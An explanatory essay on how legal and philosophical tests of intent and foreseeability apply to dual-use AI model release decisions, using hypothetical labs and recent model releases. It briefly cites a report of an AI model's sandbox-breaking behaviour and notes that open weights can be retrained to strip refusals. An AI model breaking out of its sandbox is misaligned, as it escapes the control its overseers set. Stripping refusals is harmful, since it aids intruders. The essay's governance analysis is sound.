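# Tests for intent and foreseeability in dual-use AI model release decisions

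## Release decisions and the mental states behind them

Lawyers and moral philosophers use tests for intent and foreseeability to establish whether a person whose conduct led to harm intended it, expected it, knowingly risked it, or failed to consider it. Courts use these tests to grade crimes and to decide who pays for damage. In AI governance, they matter most for the release decision, when a developer decides whether, to whom and in what form to make a model available.

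Deciding whether to release a model is hard because many models are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both lawful and seriously harmful ends. A model that finds software flaws helps both engineers who repair them and intruders who exploit them. The developer that releases such a model usually doesn't carry out the break-ins itself. It may want them to happen, accept them for the sake of other benefits, expect them with regret, or deliberately avoid learning about them. These attitudes can look the same from outside.

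### What the developer decides

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the releases of 2018 to 2022 along a gradient of six levels. They range from systems that outsiders may not know exist to systems whose every component, including training data, can be downloaded. As releases become more open, outsiders can study and audit more, and the developer has less control. In most decisions, developers now choose among four options: open weights, hosted access, access for vetted users, and no release.

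A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and train it further. On 29 October 2026, the French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, about a trillion numbers, on the sharing platform Hugging Face, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral offers the model to programmers and to defenders against cyberattacks, and its own tests of the model as released found an average refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious cyber requests. *Beyond the binary*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, says that people who have the weights can retrain a model to remove its refusals with little cost or effort, and that open weights come with "no undo button". The developer also cannot monitor what people do with their copies. Hardware still limits use somewhat,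 since every example in Large 4's documentation runs it on eight graphics processors. That is beyond a home computer, but anyone who can rent a server can still run the model.

Under hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the developer runs or rents, and users send requests and receive answers. All eight models in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) were released without downloadable weights. One of them is Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 November. Classifiers, which are programs that screen requests, block requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) or do penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points). An older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Hosting also lets the developer keep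 records of use. When Anthropic released an earlier version, Fable 5, in June, it kept users' data for 30 days to help it detect new kinds of attack, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*.

The host of a model can update or shut down every running copy if something goes wrong. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives this as a reason to begin with hosted access for a few selected customers. The researcher Toby Shevlane calls such arrangements structured access. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes it, the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. However, an intruder who has already copied exploit code from the model's answers still has that code after losing access.

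Developers usually give vetted users access by hosting the model and checking who each user is. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic invites organisations with beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine to apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). For the June versions, Anthropic said it released the model in two forms because of its powerful capabilities. A developer that knows its users can trace misuse to a customer and cut that customer off, but Solaiman points out that it cannot fully monitor whether customers share their credentials or screens. Solaiman considers vetting unreliable for downloadable models because a recipient can send the weights to somebody else.

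The last option is to keep the model in-house. Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* mentions an unreleased Claude model that spent 11 days on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a task that Fable 5.2 agents later completed in 30 hours. A developer that keeps a model in-house can log every use and stop any of them, but lawful users get nothing from it and outside researchers cannot check what it can do.

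A developer can host a model first and publish the weights later, but it cannot recall weights once they are published. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* therefore advises developers to open a hosted version first, look for dangerous features, and release the weights only if they are confident that the systemic risk is minimal. Weights can still leak during the hosted stage, as happened in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, 12 days after its developer opened a hosted version. Mistral also released Large 4 in stages, opening a hosted preview on 6 October and publishing the weights 23 days later. But news.at reports that when the company announced the preview, it promised to release the weights by the end of the month, which left less room to act on anything the preview might reveal.

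### Dual use, misuse and accident

Dual use is a matter of degree. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes how developers can make a model less dual-use by training it to perform badly at harmful tasks. OpenAI, for instance, filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. This is much harder with a coding model, because the harmful and useful tasks may be the same. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Mozilla uses the Claude models to harden its Firefox browser, but an intruder would want the same skill to attack it.

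Anderljung and Hazell adopt a definition of misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetent use. If a coding model wipes a hospital's patient records because it misread an instruction, that is an accident. Neither the user nor the developer wanted it to happen, and everyone would welcome a fix. An intruder who has the model write code to steal the records is misusing it. In that case the model works correctly, and the harm occurs because the intruder chose it.

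Engineers forecast accidents by studying how the model fails, but to forecast misuse they have to estimate what potential misusers will want, whether they could achieve it without the model, and how they will respond to obstacles, since a person stopped by a filter can rephrase the request or go elsewhere. Misuse may also require more than the model. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a toxin designed by a model, which is harmless until somebody obtains the ingredients and makes it. Safeguards against misuse also usually burden lawful users, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

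The misuser's choice also complicates blame. The misuser intends the harm by definition, but this does not establish that the developer intended it or that the developer is innocent. Researchers disagree about whether developers share responsibility. Solaiman reports that about half of those in natural language processing believe that professionals should bear responsibility for the misuse of a system after its public release.

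### Four grades of fault

Criminal law has the most exact vocabulary for the developer's own state of mind. The *Model Penal Code* is a template that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 for state legislatures to adopt. Section 2.02 lists four grades of culpability, from most to least culpable, as purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently (Open Casebook, *MPC culpability definitions*). England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose culpability provisions the Code influenced. To illustrate all four grades, suppose a man burns a heap of garden rubbish and his neighbour's wooden fence burns down.

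He acts purposely if burning the fence is his "conscious object". This covers the man who hates the fence, for whom the harm is an end, and the man who has nothing against it but wants more light in his garden, for whom the harm is a means. Lawyers call both direct intention.

A man burning rubbish acts knowingly if he wants only to get rid of it but has piled it against a fence and is aware that the fence is "practically certain" to burn too, even if he would be glad if it survived. This state is also called oblique intention, which means acting in the belief that a result is virtually certain to follow, without aiming at it.

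Suppose instead that the heap is three metres from the fence on a dry, windy day, and the man sees that sparks could reach the fence but lights the fire anyway. He acts recklessly because he consciously disregards a "substantial and unjustifiable risk", and his conduct departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Awareness of the risk alone would not make him reckless, since a man who lit the same fire to stop a wildfire from reaching the street might run an equal risk with justification.

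He is negligent rather than reckless if the heap, the wind and the sparks are the same but he does not notice a danger he should have noticed. The Code's drafters again required a gross deviation, here from the care a reasonable person would take. Civil claims for damages require only a failure to take reasonable care, and this broader meaning is the one that suits a developer's general duty of care.

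Some of the Code's other rules matter for release decisions. The Code defines "intentionally" as "purposely", so under the Code the man who knew that the fence would burn did not burn it intentionally. English lawyers can reach the opposite result on the same facts through what they call oblique intention. Anyone who says that a developer "intended" a harm therefore has to specify which meaning they are using. Under the Code, proof of purpose also satisfies a requirement of knowledge, and proof of knowledge satisfies a requirement of recklessness. Where a statute names no mental state, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness. Finally, a person who avoids checking whether a fact exists may still count as knowing it, because the Code treats awareness of a high probability that it exists as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it does not.

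### Three labs

A man who sets a fire causes the harm directly, but when a developer releases a model, someone else carries out the harmful act. A hypothetical case shows the difficulty by keeping the harm the same and varying only what the developer wanted and knew.

In this hypothetical, three labs hold the same coding model, and the world suffers 100 serious computer intrusions a year. Publishing the weights would add 6, and hosted access would add 1. These increases are the model's marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds to what would have happened anyway. They apply to each lab as if it were the only one, since a second copy of the same weights would add little to the first. A lab that publishes its weights can still earn money from them, for example by selling support or commercial licences like the one Mistral requires from anyone who wants to offer Large 4 as a service.

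Three labs publish the weights of their models. Lab A expects $10m from lawful users against $4m in costs. It would net $5m if it hosted the model instead. Lab B expects $3m from lawful users and $5m from intruders, also against $4m in costs. Lab C is the same as Lab A except that it cancelled the test of how useful its model would be to intruders, so it has no forecast of misuse.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
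|---|---|---|---|
| Expected income from lawful users | $10m | $3m | $10m |
| Expected income from intruders | none | $5m | none |
| Costs | $4m | $4m | $4m |
| Expected net gain from publishing | $6m | $4m | $6m |
| Forecast of added intrusions a year | 6 | 6 | no forecast |
| Added intrusions a year | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Assigning each lab one of the four grades leaves some questions about its state of mind open. Lab B would lose $1m on its lawful users alone, so the project depends on the intruders' payments, but its managers could say that they wanted the payments and not the break-ins. Lab A earns nothing from intruders, but it chose release over hosting for an extra $1m, expecting six intrusions instead of one. The figures alone are not enough to decide whether it was a knowing wrongdoer, a reckless one, or a firm that made a defensible trade. Lab C cannot have known a number that it never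 obtained, but it matters a good deal whether someone cancelled the test because of the budget or because they feared the result.

An outsider has none of these figures. Developers publish weights for many reasons, including a belief in open science, a wish to increase demand for their other products, and the hope that public scrutiny will find safety problems. CFG observes that outsiders cannot verify whether a company follows its own safety framework. Public statements help only a little. According to news.at, Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and reports that it adjusted its safeguards accordingly. An outsider can infer from this that the company had noticed the risk, but not how large it thought the risk was or what finding would have stopped the release.

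Labs A, B and C could all issue that same statement, and each release adds six intrusions a year. What separates the three labs, and how could someone who has only the weights, the announcement and the damage tell them apart?

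## The moral difference between intended and foreseen harm

Moral philosophers disagree about whether aiming at a harm is worse than knowingly causing the same harm as a side effect. Those who think it is worse usually defend the principle of double effect, under which it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm intentionally. If they are right, Labs A and B may differ morally even though each release adds six intrusions a year.

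### From self-defence to the two bombers

The principle goes back to Thomas Aquinas, a 13th-century theologian who held that no private person may kill intentionally. This seemed to rule out killing an attacker to save one's own life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Aquinas answered that an act of self-defence can have two effects, saving the defender's life and killing the attacker, and that the defender need intend only the first. He added that a defender who uses more force than he needs acts unlawfully, even with a good intention.

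Later Catholic writers turned this into four conditions. The standard illustration is a pair of wartime bombers who kill the same number of civilians. The tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill people who live nearby. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. In the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s version, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets all four conditions:

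1. The act itself is good or at least morally neutral. Bombing a munitions factory in a just war can pass this condition.
2. The agent does not will the bad effect, and avoids it if he can get the good effect without it. The tactical bomber fails if he could destroy the factory just as well when nobody is near.
3. The good effect does not come about through the bad one. The terror bomber fails because his plan works only by way of the deaths. The tactical bomber's plan works through the loss of the factory.
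4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one. Even the tactical bomber fails if the factory hardly matters to the war.

Traditional Catholic writers treat the ban on intended killing as absolute. Secular defenders usually make the weaker claim that intended harm needs a stronger justification than foreseen harm. Uniacke (2013), in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, stresses that meeting the conditions shows only that an act is permissible, not that it is a duty or the right thing to do all things considered. The political theorist Michael Walzer would also require agents to keep the foreseen harm as small as they can, even if this means taking more risk themselves or giving up some of the benefit.

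### Why aiming at harm might be worse

Anyone who judges acts only by their results will see no difference between the bombers, so defenders of double effect have to explain why the aim matters. The philosopher Warren Quinn's argument concerns the use of people:

1. People do not exist to serve other people's purposes, and each of them has a claim to be treated accordingly.
2. Someone who harms people as a means builds them into a plan that works through them, as if they were there for his use.
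3. Someone who harms people as a side effect does not use them in this way, since his plan would work just as well if they were absent.
4. Harming people as a means therefore wrongs them in a way that harming them as a side effect does not, and it needs a stronger justification.

Jonathan Bennett, a critic of double effect, objects that the tactical bomber treats his victims as nothing, which is in a way worse than treating them as means. FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, answers that a bomber who does not use the civilians as a means may still take their lives very seriously, and go ahead only after weighing them against the military objective. This reply applies only to those who actually did the weighing.

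Thomas Nagel offers a different argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Someone who aims at a result lets it guide their conduct, and adjusts what they do if events move away from it. But the badness of a harm is a reason to avoid it, so someone who aims at harm, even for a good end, is guided towards what should repel them. If the civilians flee to the next town, the terror bomber has a reason to follow them, while the tactical bomber has none and may be relieved that they have gone.

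### Whether permissibility depends on intention at all

Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks that asking what a person intends is the wrong way to decide whether an act is permissible. In *Self-Defense* (1991), she imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory in a town that also has a children's hospital. She thinks it would be strange to tell him that the answer depends on his intentions. He needs to know how much the factory matters and how many children are at risk, and he can't learn either by examining his own mind.

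The same objection applies to a model release. Suppose that just before publication, Lab A appoints a new chief executive who secretly hopes for the break-ins. The model, its users and the six added intrusions stay the same. It is hard to believe that the appointment alone makes a permissible release impermissible.

T. M. Scanlon develops the objection in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He argues that whether an act is permissible depends on the reasons for and against it, and that the agent's intention is not usually one of them. On this view, the terror bomber acts wrongly because nothing in his situation justifies the killing. Attacking a military target can sometimes justify civilian deaths, but he isn't attacking one.

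Scanlon still thinks that intention matters, because it affects an act's meaning, which he defines as the significance that the agent's reasons have for other people. A man may visit his sick uncle because he is fond of him or because he hopes to inherit his house. An uncle who learns that his nephew came for the inheritance has good reason to think differently of the visit and of his nephew. Scanlon similarly thinks that to blame someone is to change one's relationship with them in response to the attitudes their conduct reveals. A regulator who accepted his view would decide whether to allow a release based on its effects and the alternatives, but would want to know the developer's reasons before relying on its next forecast.

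FitzPatrick (2003) defends double effect against Thomson in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*. He argues that she and others misread the principle when they take it to make permissibility depend on a particular agent's character, and he restates it using the distinction between a type of act and a single instance of that type. This restatement could handle the case of the new chief executive, because one can ask whether that type of release is justifiable without asking who is in charge. But it also makes the developer's actual state of mind less important to the verdict, which is much of what Thomson and Scanlon wanted.

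### Whether Lab B intends the break-ins

If intention matters, defenders of double effect also have to explain what counts as intended, because people can describe their aims very narrowly. Bennett imagined a terror bomber who says he needs the civilians only to appear dead until the war ends, so their actual deaths are a side effect. In Philippa Foot's example, explorers are trapped in a cave because a large man is stuck in the exit. They blow him up with dynamite and say they meant to clear the way, not to kill him. If these excuses work, hardly anybody intends harm and double effect forbids almost nothing. Philosophers call this the closeness problem, because the natural reply is that the aim and the harm are too close to separate.

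FitzPatrick thinks that Bennett's bomber has mostly misdescribed his own plan. The bomber makes people appear dead by killing them, so the killing is his method. He might be just as happy if a miracle left them all unconscious instead, but this shows only that he doesn't want their deaths for their own sake.

The explorers need a different answer, since they do not blow the man up by killing him. FitzPatrick therefore asks whether the thing aimed at merely causes the harm or constitutes it. The man's being killed consists in his being blown up, rather than following from it later, so anyone who knows this and aims at blowing him up also aims at killing him. By contrast, suppose a woman cuts an attacker on Monday to get away, foreseeing that he will die of the wound on Tuesday. The cut causes his death but does not constitute it, so she can intend the cut without intending the death. FitzPatrick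 admits that there will be grey areas between the two cases.

Quinn asks whether the agent deliberately involved the victims in something that served his purpose through their involvement, and whether they came to harm as a result, rather than whether he intended the harm itself. Bennett's bomber clearly did this to the civilians, however he describes their deaths. FitzPatrick objects with a variation in which a bomber plans to destroy an evacuated city that the enemy government believes is full, learns at the last minute that the people have returned, and bombs it anyway. This bomber's plan never needed them there, so on Quinn's test he does not use them, although Quinn would want to class him with the terror bomber.

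Lab B's managers have a better excuse than the bomber or the explorers, because they need the intruders' $5m but do not need anybody to lose anything. Suppose the intruders pay for technical support in advance. The excuse succeeds on FitzPatrick's test, since a payment in March does not constitute a break-in in June, and the intruder's own decision comes between the two. Quinn's test gives much the same result. Lab B deliberately involves the intruders in its business, but they are not the people who get hurt. The lab does profit from the victims' existence, since nobody would pay for help with break-ins if there were nobody to break into, but its income does not depend on what happens to them after the money arrives.

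Suppose instead that the intruders pay Lab B a share of whatever they steal. The thefts are now a means to the lab's income, and both repairs work. On Quinn's test, the lab uses the victims because it earns its money through their losses. On FitzPatrick's, the managers cannot say that they wanted the thefts but not the losses, because an intruder's taking the money is the victim's losing it.

It would be odd if the morality of Lab B's business depended on when its customers pay. Nagel's argument better explains what is wrong with both contracts. If intruders complained that the model's refusals got in their way, Lab B would have a commercial reason to remove the refusals, while Lab A would not. Lab B may not want any break-ins, but its revenue gives it an incentive to make them easier. Michael Bratman's account of intention is also relevant here, because it concerns how an aim shapes a person's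 further planning.

In *What have I done?*, Chappell (2013) rejects closeness as a criterion and says our ordinary shared understanding of an action settles what the agent intends. By that standard, Lab B is selling help to burglars, which most people would condemn without calling it burglary. But people may choose ordinary descriptions to fit a verdict they have already reached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Joshua Knobe in which moral judgements influenced whether people described a side effect as intentional.

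### What Lab A still has to justify

Lab A earns nothing from intruders and would be glad if they all stayed away, so it does not intend the break-ins under any of these tests. This does not make its release permissible, because the other conditions still apply. Similarly, doctors may not treat the pain of kidney stones with potentially lethal doses of opiates, even if they intend only to relieve the pain.

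Lab A also intends to give intruders the model. FitzPatrick discusses a bomber who destroys a whole area to kill one militant in it. The bomber can't say that he was trying to hit the militant and not the civilians, because destroying an area constitutes destroying the people inside. Similarly, publishing the weights gives the model to everyone, including intruders, so a lab that knowingly publishes them can't call the intruders' access a side effect. The comparison doesn't extend to the break-ins themselves, which are a further step that Lab A foresees some intruders will take.

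Whether the lab may publish the model depends largely on the alternative. Publishing nets the lab $6m and adds six intrusions, while hosting would net $5m and add one. The lab gains $1m per added intrusion if the alternative is no release, but only $200,000 if the alternative is hosting.

Suppose a serious intrusion costs its victims $600,000 on average. Six intrusions would cost them $3.6m, less than the lab's $6m, so publishing passes a crude version of the fourth condition. But hosting would cost victims only $600,000 and leave the lab with $5m. At any average loss between $200,000 and $1m, publishing produces more gain than loss, yet its net gain is smaller than that of hosting.

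These sums treat a dollar gained by the lab as equal to a dollar lost by a stranger, which favours the lab. They also leave out what lawful users gain from having the weights, such as the freedom to study the model or run it on confidential data. If those gains are large enough, they could justify publication. Double effect does not require Lab A to choose the option with the best total. The clause in the second condition about getting the good effect without the bad is the more demanding part of the doctrine.

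On a strict reading, that clause does not help the victims, because hosting costs the lab $1m and still adds an intrusion. Uniacke thinks that any reasonable reading has to compare costs and risks, and Walzer's extra condition would require the lab to give up some benefit. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* similarly says that life scientists should consider whether another approach would bring similar benefits with less risk. Lab A therefore has to explain why $1m is too much to pay to prevent five serious intrusions a year, and saying that it never wanted anyone to be hurt does not explain this.

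### Harm through another person's choice

Biologists faced this problem before AI developers did. Research on how a disease spreads can help both vaccine makers and weapon makers. *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) describes a dilemma between promoting good and providing the means to do harm. In a passage that appears in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a paper on synthetic biology, Miller and Selgelid trace the dilemma to what other people might do, such as stealing dangerous agents or using the research. Their 2008 book, which has the same title as their 2007 work, concludes that well-intentioned scientists should sometimes avoid a project because its potential for misuse is great.

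Uniacke finds that such cases are not typical examples of double effect. The tactical bomber is nearly certain that his own bomb will kill civilians, whereas a researcher often cannot estimate the probability of misuse, partly because it depends on someone else's decision. But she sees no reason in principle why the bad effect could not include another person's act. Her closest parallel is someone who becomes a bartender, foreseeing that despite all due care they will almost certainly one day serve a customer who drives drunk and may kill someone.

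People can more easily deny intending a result when it depends on someone else's choice. FitzPatrick gives the example of a teacher who fails a student, knowing that the student will lose financial aid under university rules. The teacher can say that the grade was deserved and that the loss of aid is the university's doing. A developer might say the same about intruders. On Uniacke's view, this doesn't end the developer's responsibility. She holds a person accountable for what somebody else does if the person could reasonably foresee it and provided the means or the opportunity. Anyone in that position also has a stronger duty to prevent the harm than a bystander does.

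Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, is more hopeful about double effect because it makes people distinguish what they intend from what they can foresee and from what they cannot. He also values Quinn's idea that it gives each person "some veto power" over attempts to improve the world at their expense. But he worries that dual-use decisions usually involve groups rather than individuals, and that with very new technologies nobody may know which effects to weigh. Williams-Jones, in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, goes further, arguing that the concept of dual use should shift attention from intent to managing risk, since research passes between many people and no one oversees all its uses. This argument fits basic research better than a model release, where one company decides at a particular moment whether to publish.

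All three labs provide the means, so on Uniacke's account their responsibility depends on what they could reasonably foresee. Labs A and B foresaw the intrusions, and Lab C's lack of a forecast doesn't excuse it if a reasonable developer would have expected them. When the duty to prevent misuse applies also depends on the form of release. A developer that hosts its model can cut off a user, just as a bartender can stop serving a customer who has had too much. A developer that publishes the weights can't cut users off, so it has to take almost all its precautions before publication.

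## Counterfactual tests of intention

Both sides in the debate over double effect assume that we can distinguish harms someone intended from harms they only foresaw. Philosophers and lawyers often use counterfactual tests to do this. They infer what someone intended from what that person would have done, or how they would have judged the result, if the facts had been different.

### The test of failure

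R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, tests for intention by asking whether the agent would count the action as at least partly a failure if the harm had not occurred. He explains in *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a chapter of his book *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, that an action at least partly fails when an intended effect does not occur, whereas the absence of a merely foreseen effect has no bearing on whether the agent succeeded.

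One of Duff's examples is Mrs Hyam, who set fire to Mrs Booth's house to frighten her into leaving town. Two of Mrs Booth's daughters died. Mrs Hyam's plan would have failed if the house had not caught fire, but it would have succeeded completely if everyone had escaped and Mrs Booth had then left town. On this test, Mrs Hyam intended the fire but not the deaths.

People intend the means they choose as well as the end they pursue. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) cites an English case from 1960 in which a man offered a mayor a bribe in order to expose corruption. The man did not want the mayor to be corrupt, but his plan depended on it, and the court held that he intended to corrupt a public official. However, Duff says that people may want a side effect without intending it, provided that they do not act in order to bring it about. For example, a manager at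 Lab A who would enjoy seeing a rival hacked does not intend the hack if the prospect of it played no part in the decision to release the model.

If no intruder ever touched Lab A's model, the lab would still make its $6m and would have nothing to regret. Lab B would lose $1m and count the release as a failure. Its managers could still use their excuse that they needed only the payments, which is the closeness problem again. Duff insists that an action is intentional or unintentional only under a particular description. A man who drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned drinks the wine intentionally and the poison unintentionally. Lab B's managers would accept that they intended "selling support to intruders" but reject "helping intruders to break in".

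If a lab has spent money training its model to refuse to help intruders, each break-in that uses the model is a partial failure of that effort. This is much better evidence that the lab did not intend the break-ins than indifference to them would be.

### The removal test

A second way to test intention, the removal test, is to ask whether someone would still have acted if the harm had been impossible and they had known it. If so, they did not need the harm as a reason. Their knowledge matters because people can intend things that cannot happen. Under an English statute of 1981, for example, a man who tries to set off a bomb can be guilty of an attempt even if undercover police sold him fake explosives.

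Under the removal test, Lab A would still net $6m without intruders and would release its model, while Lab B would lose $1m and would not. Lab C gets the same result as Lab A, because cancelling a test of misuse did not change its income. The removal test therefore does not distinguish a lab that examined the risk from one that avoided examining it.

The counterfactual test also fails on a fourth lab. Lab D expects $5m from lawful users and $5m from intruders, with $4m in costs, and it advertises to both groups.

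| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net gain with intruders | $6m | $4m | $6m |
| Net gain without intruders | $6m | −$1m | $1m |
| Releases without intruders? | yes | no | yes |

The removal test detects a motive only if the agent would not have acted without it, so it misses both of Lab D's motives, each of which would have been enough. Lab D courts intruders and gets half its income from them, but it would still net $1m and release without them, so on this test it does not intend to serve them. By the same reasoning, it does not intend to serve lawful users either, which would mean that it published its model for no reason. Duff's test does better here, because a lab that planned on $6m and made $1m would consider its release a partial failure.

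The answer also depends on what the test removes. If it removes the intruders, it also removes their payments. If the intruders instead pay in advance and their break-ins fail for some unexplained reason, Lab B keeps its $4m and would release, a result that favours its managers. The first version is more realistic, since few people would pay for help with something they knew to be impossible.

### Formal definitions

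Researchers in cognitive science and computer science have stated these tests precisely enough for a program to apply them. They give the agent a utility, a number for how much it values each possible outcome. They assume it picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. For the labs, utility can be net gain in millions of dollars, with not releasing worth zero.

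Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, draw a choice as an influence diagram. It has nodes for decisions, for facts about the world and for utilities, with arrows from causes to effects. They then identify the intention in three steps:

1. Find the best policy, σ∗. A policy σ settles every decision, and its expected utility is EU(σ) = Σ P(ζ | σ) × U(ζ). Here ζ is one complete outcome, P(ζ | σ) is its probability if the agent follows σ, U(ζ) is its total utility, and Σ means adding up over all outcomes.
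2. Find the best foreseen outcome, F. This is the ζ for which U(ζ) × P(ζ | σ∗) is largest.
3. Find a set of nodes, I, whose deletion from the diagram would change the best policy, and which contains no smaller set that would also do so. The agent intends these nodes to take the values they have in F.

Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. She would still throw the switch if the one person were deleted from the diagram, but not if the five were, because throwing it takes a little effort. She therefore intends to save the five and does not intend to kill the one. The definition also handles Lab D, because the set I can contain several nodes. Publication remains worthwhile if either group's payments are deleted but not if both are, so Lab D intends to collect both.

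In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) illustrate the problem of several sufficient motives with a murderer called Louis. He plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and he values each death at 50 units. He would still have planted it if either of them had been certain to survive, because it would kill the other. A test that considers each victim separately therefore implies that he intended to kill neither.

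Their answer is to test sets of outcomes, and to guarantee outcomes rather than delete them. They ask whether the agent would still bother to act if it were going to get those outcomes anyway. An agent that does action *a* intends to affect a set of variables O if O is part of some set O′ that satisfies

Σ Pr(s) × u(a, s) ≤ max Σ Pr(s) × u(a′, s, O′ₐ)

and no smaller part of O′ satisfies it. The symbols have these meanings:

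- s is a causal setting, which is a model of what causes what together with the background facts. Σ adds up over all the settings that the agent considers possible.
- Pr(s) is the probability that the agent gives to s before acting.
- u(a, s) is the utility of the world that results if the agent does *a* in s.
- a′ is an alternative action. It comes from a reference set, REF(a), and "max" picks the best one in the set.
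- O′ₐ means that the variables in O′ keep the values they would have had under *a*, even though the agent does a′.

For Lab D, *a* is publishing, which is worth 5 + 5 − 4 = 6, and *a′* is not publishing. If the lab were guaranteed the intruders' money even without publishing, not publishing would be worth 5, so it would still publish. The same is true of the lawful users' money. If it were guaranteed both, not publishing would be worth 10, and it would not publish. The smallest set of guaranteed payments that would change its decision therefore contains both. When costs and income add up, as they do here, guaranteeing a payment and deleting it always give the same answer.

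The rule against unnecessary members excludes side effects. Lab A would stop caring about publication if it were guaranteed $10m from lawful users, so the six intrusions are not in the set. But the rule gives an odd result for Lab B, whose managers presumably wanted the income from both intruders and lawful users. The intruders' $5m is more than the $4m Lab B nets by publishing, so that payment is enough by itself, and the $3m from lawful users counts as a side effect. The definition identifies the income that would have been enough to motivate the managers, which is not always the same as the income they wanted.

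To intend a particular result, rather than just to affect a variable, an agent must also consider the result possible and expect no other possible value of the variable to have higher utility. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the operation goes wrong and the patient dies, she didn't intend the death.

The definition leaves two choices to whoever builds the causal model, and either can change which outcomes count as intended. One is how to divide the world into variables, and the closeness problem reappears in this choice. In a variant of the trolley problem, the trolley stops only because it hits a man on a loop of track. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find that the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him if the collision and his death are separate variables, and that she intends to kill him if they are a single variable.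 Similarly, a causal model with one variable for "intruders pay and break in" implies that Lab B intends the break-ins, while a causal model with two variables implies that it intends only the payments.

The other choice is the reference set, meaning the alternatives the action is compared with. In one of their examples, a man can save Tom and Jim, which would ruin his new shoes, or save George, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and counts the trouble of a rescue as a loss of 1, so he saves George for a utility of 9 rather than the other two for 8.5. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends to save George. If it also contains saving Tom and Jim, he intends to save his shoes as well. Similarly, Lab A intends to earn money from lawful users when release is compared with no release, and to keep the extra $1m when it is compared with hosting.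 Neither comparison shows that the lab intends the break-ins, but the second shows that it preferred the extra $1m to preventing five of them.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object to the requirement that an intended result be the best one possible. They imagine a system that recommends videos and gains utility when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system its highest utility, although it has no influence over this. Under the 2018 definition, it intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues therefore guarantee outcomes only in the circumstances where they gave the agent a reason. In their definition, an agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables O in a setting e if

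E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, Y(π) in W]

E[U | π] is the expected total utility of following π, and π̂ is an alternative policy from a reference set. Y is a set of variables that includes O, and Y(π) stands for the values they would have under π. For each variable in Y, W lists the settings in which the agent is guaranteed that variable's value under π, and e must be on the list for every variable in O. Neither Y nor any list in W may contain anything unnecessary.

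Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause only what it believes its decision causes. Even if Lab B wanted all 106 intrusions that follow its release, it would intentionally cause at most the six it believes the release added. Whether those six would have happened without the release is a separate factual question.

### The insurance bomber

All these definitions capture only direct intention, so they miss harms that an agent is sure will happen but does not need to achieve its goal. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, illustrates this with an example from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. The owner of an aircraft puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the passengers, but he knows they will almost certainly die if it explodes.

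Ashton gives the owner a utility of 100 for the insurance money, 1 for going shopping instead, and *k* for the passengers' deaths, where *k* is negative. Planting the bomb is worth 100 + *k*. If the owner were guaranteed the money anyway, he would go shopping for a utility of 101, so he intends to collect the money. If only the deaths were guaranteed, shopping would be worth 1 + *k*, which is 99 less than planting the bomb. He would still plant it, so he does not intend the deaths. Ashton reaches the same conclusion under the 2015 definition, since the owner would also plant the bomb if the passengers were going to survive.

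For any *k* above −99, the owner plants the bomb and, under the definitions, does not intend the deaths. The verdict is the same whether he would grieve for the passengers (*k* = −90) or hardly cares (*k* = −1).

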